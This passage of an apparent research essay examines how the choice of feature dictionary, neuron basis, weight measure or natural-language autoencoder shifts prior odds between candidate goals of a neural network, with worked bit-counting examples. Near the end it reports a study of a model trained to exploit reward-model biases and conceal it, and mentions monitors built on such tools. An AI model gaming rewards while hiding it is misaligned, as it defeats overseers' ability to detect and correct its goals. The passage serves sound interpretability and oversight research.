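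Later work has found the same weakness in other methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several, including some that learn from easy labelled examples, and found that highly prominent features reduced the accuracy of all of them. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods gave labels that agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their factual correctness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on a concept that wasn't prominent at all, a person's preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance at guessing which of two poems the person preferred.

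A preference for prominent features isn't necessarily wrong in a goal prior, since the experiments on extractability suggest that training often builds on features that are easy to read. But an analyst who wants this preference should state it and choose its strength, because otherwise the wording of the prompts will determine how strong it is.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how much the prior odds between two candidate goals vary across dictionaries. The closest evidence is that Zhang and colleagues' reward model fitted the data about equally well when they quadrupled the number of latents, but this concerns fit rather than the prior. That change would alter the prior even if no latent split or merged, because each latent in a goal would take 2 more bits to name. A five-latent goal's description would grow by 8 bits more than a one-latent goal's, so the odds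 of the one-latent goal against the five-latent goal would rise by a factor of 256.

In one study, the choice of dictionary changed a result related to reward. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla (2026) trained an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B on data selected by the reward for solving problems. A subset of its 16,384 latents separated good solutions from bad ones with a score of 0.79, where 1 means the groups are perfectly distinct and 0 means they overlap. A generic autoencoder trained without the reward scored 0.01, and none of its latents distinguished the two groups.

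Nagilla found that the reward-based dictionary's separation of good and bad solutions mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. For example, 99% of the good solutions put their final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Part of the 0.79 score is also overfitting, because the latents were chosen on the same data. An analyst using this dictionary might conclude that the model represents good reasoning and could have it as a goal, while one using the generic dictionary would find no such candidate, and neither conclusion would be safe. The reward-based dictionary does provide a short description for a candidate goal, but "finish the answer" would fit that description better than "reason well".

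## Can one dictionary be justified over the others?

No known test shows that one feature dictionary is the correct one for a network. Some tests rule out bad dictionaries, and an analyst can average over the rest, but each test depends on a choice, such as which inputs to use or how much error to accept. Alternatives to a trained dictionary, such as the network's neurons, its weights or descriptions in plain words, involve similar choices.

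Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). In their experiments, small dictionaries were incomplete and the latents of large ones often weren't atomic. They conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. That advice is hard to follow for a goal prior. An analyst detecting toxic text can score each dictionary on labelled examples, but nobody has such labels for a network whose goal is unknown.

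### Grue and natural properties

The general problem is older than neural networks. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date.

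Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" needs a date only if the speaker starts with "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't show that "grue" is more complicated. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs the date to define "green", because green things are grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

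The same construction works in CoinRun. Let "coall" mean the coin in the 100,000 training levels and the wall in all other levels, and let "woin" mean the reverse. An agent that gets the coin in every training level also gets the coall in those levels. In a dictionary with one latent for each invented property, "get the coall" needs one name, while "get the coin" needs two names and a condition. Counting bits gives no reason to reject this dictionary.

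Goodman preferred words that people had already used successfully in predictions, so a goal prior based on his approach would again rely on a list of human concepts. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argued instead that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of the words people use. Perfectly natural properties, perhaps mass and charge, mark real similarities between things. Any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

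Lewis applied this to desires as well. Someone's behaviour might fit a desire for a long life just as well as it fits a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis thought we should attribute the first desire because it is more natural.

An analyst building a goal prior needs to know which properties work as single units in the particular network, which isn't quite the same as knowing which are natural in Lewis's sense. AlphaZero's unnamed chess concept would have a very long definition in terms of mass and charge, yet the program represents it as one direction. Even an odd property like "coall" could work as a single unit if training happened to produce it. The proposals for choosing a dictionary are, in effect, different tests for this network-specific kind of naturalness.

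### What the invariance theorem covers

The invariance theorem applies only to universal languages, meaning ones in which one can write any computable procedure. Its constant is the cost of translating between them. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program for $x$ in language $U$. If an interpreter for language $V$, written in $U$, takes $c_{UV}$ bits, then one can always send the interpreter followed by the best program in $V$. So

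$$K_U(x)\leq K_V(x)+c_{UV},$$

and the same holds with the languages swapped. For two goals $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\Big|\big[K_U(a)-K_U(b)\big]-\big[K_V(a)-K_V(b)\big]\Big|\leq c_{UV}+c_{VU}.$$

There is therefore a limit to how much the two languages can disagree about which goal is simpler. But if each interpreter takes 200 bits, that limit is 400 bits, or a factor of about $10^{120}$ in the odds, while most of the gaps between goals in the earlier examples were below 50 bits.

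Switching between universal languages changes the length of a goal's shortest description by at most a fixed constant. Feature dictionaries don't have even this guarantee, because a list of features with weights isn't a universal language. A weighted sum of one dictionary's latents can't serve as an interpreter for another dictionary. If one dictionary has a latent for coins and no combination of latents in the other tracks them, "get the coin" has a short description in the first and none in the second, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

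An analyst could let a dictionary describe features it lacks by reserving a code for "define a new direction" and then listing the direction's coordinates. Every linear feature would then have a finite description in every dictionary. But for activations with 2,048 dimensions, at 8 bits per coordinate, the list takes 16,384 bits. This makes the prior probability of a goal based on a missing feature too low for any realistic amount of observed behaviour to overcome.

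### The dictionary that compresses best

One proposal is to choose the dictionary that describes the network's activations in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the values of the active latents, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active on a token and each value takes $B$ bits, the message takes at most about

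$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits}.$$

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each one takes longer to name. For GPT-2, with $B=7$, the formula gives:

| Way of sending the activations | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| All 768 numbers directly | 5,376 |
| 25,000 latents, 65 active | 1,405 |
| A separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The ordinary dictionary needs the fewest bits either way, though it reconstructs only 93% of the variance while the other two are exact. Doubling it to 50,000 latents would save bits only if about three fewer latents were active per token. If training minimised only the number of active latents, it would keep enlarging the dictionary until each input had its own latent.

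The method also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose a coin is in view in 10% of frames and an enemy in another 10%, and the two appear together in only 1%, as they would if they were independent. If each has its own latent, it takes 0.938 bits per frame to send which latents are on. Adding a third latent for "coin and enemy", and using the other two only when one object appears alone, lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the message to 0.954 bits. If the two objects appear together in 8% of frames, the third latent is worth adding because it shortens the message to 0.685 bits.

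Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The latents resembled whole digits in the widest dictionaries and small fragments in the narrowest. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents for longer pen strokes that several digits share. The result is sensible, but they do not guarantee that an autoencoder finds the true features behind the data.

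For goals, the main weakness is that the best code for the activations depends on the inputs. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the wall always appear together, so one latent for the pair takes half as many bits as two separate latents. The method would therefore merge the two objects that an analyst most needs to tell apart.

Which dictionary is best also depends on the amount of text. A new latent for GPT-2 needs a decoder column of 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits. If the latent is active on one token in 100,000 and saves 50 bits each time, it takes about 11 million tokens to save as many bits as the column needs. A rare feature such as "someone is checking this work" might therefore belong in the best dictionary only if the sample is large.

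Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest arranging latents in trees, where a narrow latent can be active only if its parent is. This could help with feature splitting. In the earlier dictionary of 65,536 latents, specifying the goal "get the coin" took 45.4 bits because coins had three latents. If the three shared a parent that could be used to specify goals, it would take about 16 bits.

### Features that recur

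Another option is to keep only the features that reappear when the analyst changes the random seed, or even the network. In the comparison of 96 dictionaries, about half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, so this filter would still leave many features.

Researchers have also designed autoencoders to be more consistent. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), by Fel and colleagues, requires each decoder column to be a weighted average of real activations, which limits how much the directions vary between runs. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Thasarathan and colleagues, trains one set of latents on several vision networks at once, so latents computed from one network's activations can also reconstruct the activations of the others.

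Consistency across runs is easy to get and is not enough to justify a dictionary. PCA returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but an analyst has little reason to think that a network's goals refer to them. Runs may agree only because a constraint imposes the same assumption on all of them.

Recurrence would be stronger evidence if theory showed that only the true features could recur. Shi and colleagues review when a decoder can recover the values of overlapping features. A single linear map needs a layer whose width grows almost as the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for a sparse solution need only a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

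These results assume the directions are given, and finding them is harder. In the earlier plane with three directions, an activation of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ could be a coin plus a wall or a fourth feature with its own direction. Telling these apart requires frames with a coin but no wall, or a wall but no coin, and the training levels have none. Every seed could then produce the same latent, merging coin and wall. The remedy is to include inputs that vary the objects separately, even if the network never saw them in training.

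Comparing different networks also filters out the quirks of any one network, which is a problem because an unusual goal can depend on such a quirk. Suppose one agent in a hundred learned to seek out a particular background object. A dictionary of shared features would probably leave out that object, and therefore the one candidate goal that explains the agent's behavior.

### Averaging over dictionaries

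An analyst who can't choose between dictionaries can give each one a probability $P(D)$ and average the priors:

$$P(\text{goal})=\sum_D P(D)\,P(\text{goal}\mid D).$$

Of the two invented CoinRun dictionaries in the previous section, one gave odds of 8,192 to 1 for "get the coin" and the other gave odds of 716 million to 1 for "go right". If the two are weighted equally, the combined result depends on whether the analyst averages the probabilities, as the formula requires, or the numbers of bits.

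| What the analyst averages | "Get the coin" | "Go right" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 15 bits | 17 bits | 4 to 1 for "get the coin" |
| Numbers of bits | 29.7 bits | 21.5 bits | 296 to 1 for "go right" |

Averaging probabilities is correct if exactly one of the dictionaries is right and the analyst doesn't know which. Each goal's average depends mostly on its shortest description, so the extreme odds mostly cancel, leaving odds of 4 to 1 that a single missed coin would outweigh. Those odds come only from the sizes of the dictionaries, since naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 2 fewer bits than naming one out of 65,536. If the analyst gave the larger dictionary a probability of 80%, the odds would be even.

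Averaging over $M$ equally weighted dictionaries adds at most $\log_2 M$ bits to a goal's shortest description in any of them. For 96 dictionaries that is 6.6 bits, far less than the constant the invariance theorem usually allows. Averaging also makes a goal more probable if its features recur across dictionaries. If each dictionary has 16,384 latents, a goal based on a latent found in all 96 takes 14 bits, while one based on a latent found in a single dictionary takes 20.6. The filter for recurring features would have removed the second goal entirely, whereas averaging leaves it 96 times less probable than the first.

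Averaging over the dictionaries with weights $P(D)$ seems the most sensible default, but it can't correct an error that all the dictionaries share. The weights also need a justification. An analyst who trains nine large dictionaries and one small one, and then weights all ten equally, has given large dictionaries a combined probability of 90% without a reason.

### Features that change behaviour when altered

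The analyst could also keep only features that change the network's behaviour as expected when altered. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, and a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Interventions can take a lot of compute for large dictionaries, though early work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) finds that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model.

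This test rules out features that the network represents but doesn't use, which compression and consistency can't do. It is less good at choosing between features that affect behaviour. A small change $v$ to the activations changes a measured behaviour by approximately $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that behaviour with respect to the activations, so every direction that isn't perpendicular to $g$ has some effect.

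Suppose that adding the coin direction makes an agent approach coins 20 percentage points more often, and adding the wall direction does the same for walls. Adding an equal mixture of the two, with the same total length, should raise both by about 14 points, so the mixture passes the intervention test too. Interventions can identify the part of activation space that matters without showing how to divide it into features, and a sparse prior depends on that division.

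Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered open-weight language models with the output directions of individual neurons. These directions require no extra training and worked about as well as trained steering methods. This is evidence that quite different vocabularies can steer a model successfully, so successful steering can't justify choosing either a trained dictionary or the neurons over the other.

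Failures are hard to interpret as well. When steering didn't work in Craftax, the agent might have had no goal representation, or the experimenters might have altered the wrong direction. The invented word "coall" is a problem here too, because a coin latent and a coall latent predict the same effects in every training level, and only interventions in new levels can distinguish them.

### The network's own neurons

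A prior over neurons wouldn't depend on an autoencoder's size or random seed. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries partly because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but several studies from late 2026 argue that neurons are easier to understand than this suggests.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

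A neuron's effect on the output can be simpler than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Because this neuron has two unrelated triggers but one effect, an analyst could reasonably count it as one feature or as two.

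In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing", but thinks this matters little in interpretability. It matters more in a goal prior, because naming a neuron takes the same number of bits whether it stands for one possible goal or a mixture of two. Using neurons as the dictionary therefore moves Goodman's problem from choosing a dictionary to describing its entries.

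Neurons may also be too fine-grained for short descriptions of goals. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are for predicting ordinary text, and a goal might involve far fewer neurons. Still, naming even 100 of the largest model's roughly 1.3 million neurons takes about 1,500 bits, so the prior would penalise a goal spread over many neurons, just as it penalised the maze agent's eleven cheese channels.

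### Measuring the cost in the weights

An analyst can avoid features by measuring how much the weights must change for a network to adopt each goal, as in the comparison of narrow and general harmful advice. This has an advantage over every dictionary because training works by adjusting the weights. If training favours small changes, their size could be relevant even when nobody can interpret the changes.

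One way to turn size into bits is a Gaussian prior on the change $\Delta w$, under which the relative cost is

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}.$$

If one goal requires a change of length 1 and another a change of length 1.2, the second goal's penalty is about 32 bits larger with $\sigma=0.1$ and 3.5 bits larger with $\sigma=0.3$. The analyst has to choose $\sigma$, just as they had to choose $\beta$ for the earlier prior over features.

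Weights are also a kind of vocabulary. If a hidden unit passes on its input when positive and outputs zero otherwise, multiplying its incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But if both weights start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01, so a complexity measure based on that sum becomes about fifty times as large for the same function. One can defend using the original weights because training adjusted those, but that defence ties the measure to a particular training method.

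The analyst would also need to start from an earlier checkpoint. The finished network requires no change to reach the goal it already has, so starting there would make the result circular. And someone has to train a version of the network for each candidate goal, which leaves out goals that nobody has thought of. Shi and colleagues describe methods that split a network's weights into components without naming a goal first, but an analyst who counted those components would be using a dictionary again.

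### Translating activations into words

Some recent tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of using a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of a language model. One copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The other receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. The trained tools recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

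The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by first training the models on summaries and then penalising large departures from that starting point. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French worsened reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that the information is mostly in their meaning rather than in a hidden code.

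The most relevant test for goal priors used a model trained to exploit 47 supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias. The text tool's output did mention reward-model bias, and AI agents that used the tool could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data. In a dictionary of 1,024 features, specifying the goal with 47 separate habit features would take about 271 bits, while specifying it with a single feature for reward-model bias would take 10.

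But the analyst still has to choose which layer to examine. The output of a text tool trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. Two analysts who chose different layers could therefore disagree about whether the model has one simple goal or a long list of habits.

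The texts also contain errors. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than specific details. Readers can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's goals. One partial check is to edit a description and steer the model with the result. When the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the steering succeeded about half the time.

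Anthropic already bases monitors for its production models on such tools, but Lindsey (2026) cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also says the team has moved away from trying to decompose networks completely, partly because current safety work needs answers sooner. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out a model's concepts as tokens. It needs no separate dictionary of latents, but a concept without a suitable token may not show up clearly.

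Language is useful for a goal prior because it is open-ended. People can combine words or define new ones, so a missing concept adds a sentence to a goal's description instead of thousands of bits. But the prior would again depend on human habits. If the analyst measured a goal's length by how many bits a language model needs to encode its description, goals that people often write about would get short encodings, whether or not the network has a feature for them. "Get the coin on every second level" would again count as simple for an agent that can't count levels. AlphaZero's unnamed concept would need a long paraphrase, or would be part of the 20–40% of the variance that the text leaves out.

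An analyst can keep much of the gain by using the text only to find candidate goals and taking their prior weights from the network's features. A false candidate then means only one more goal to test, whereas weights based on English would distort every comparison.
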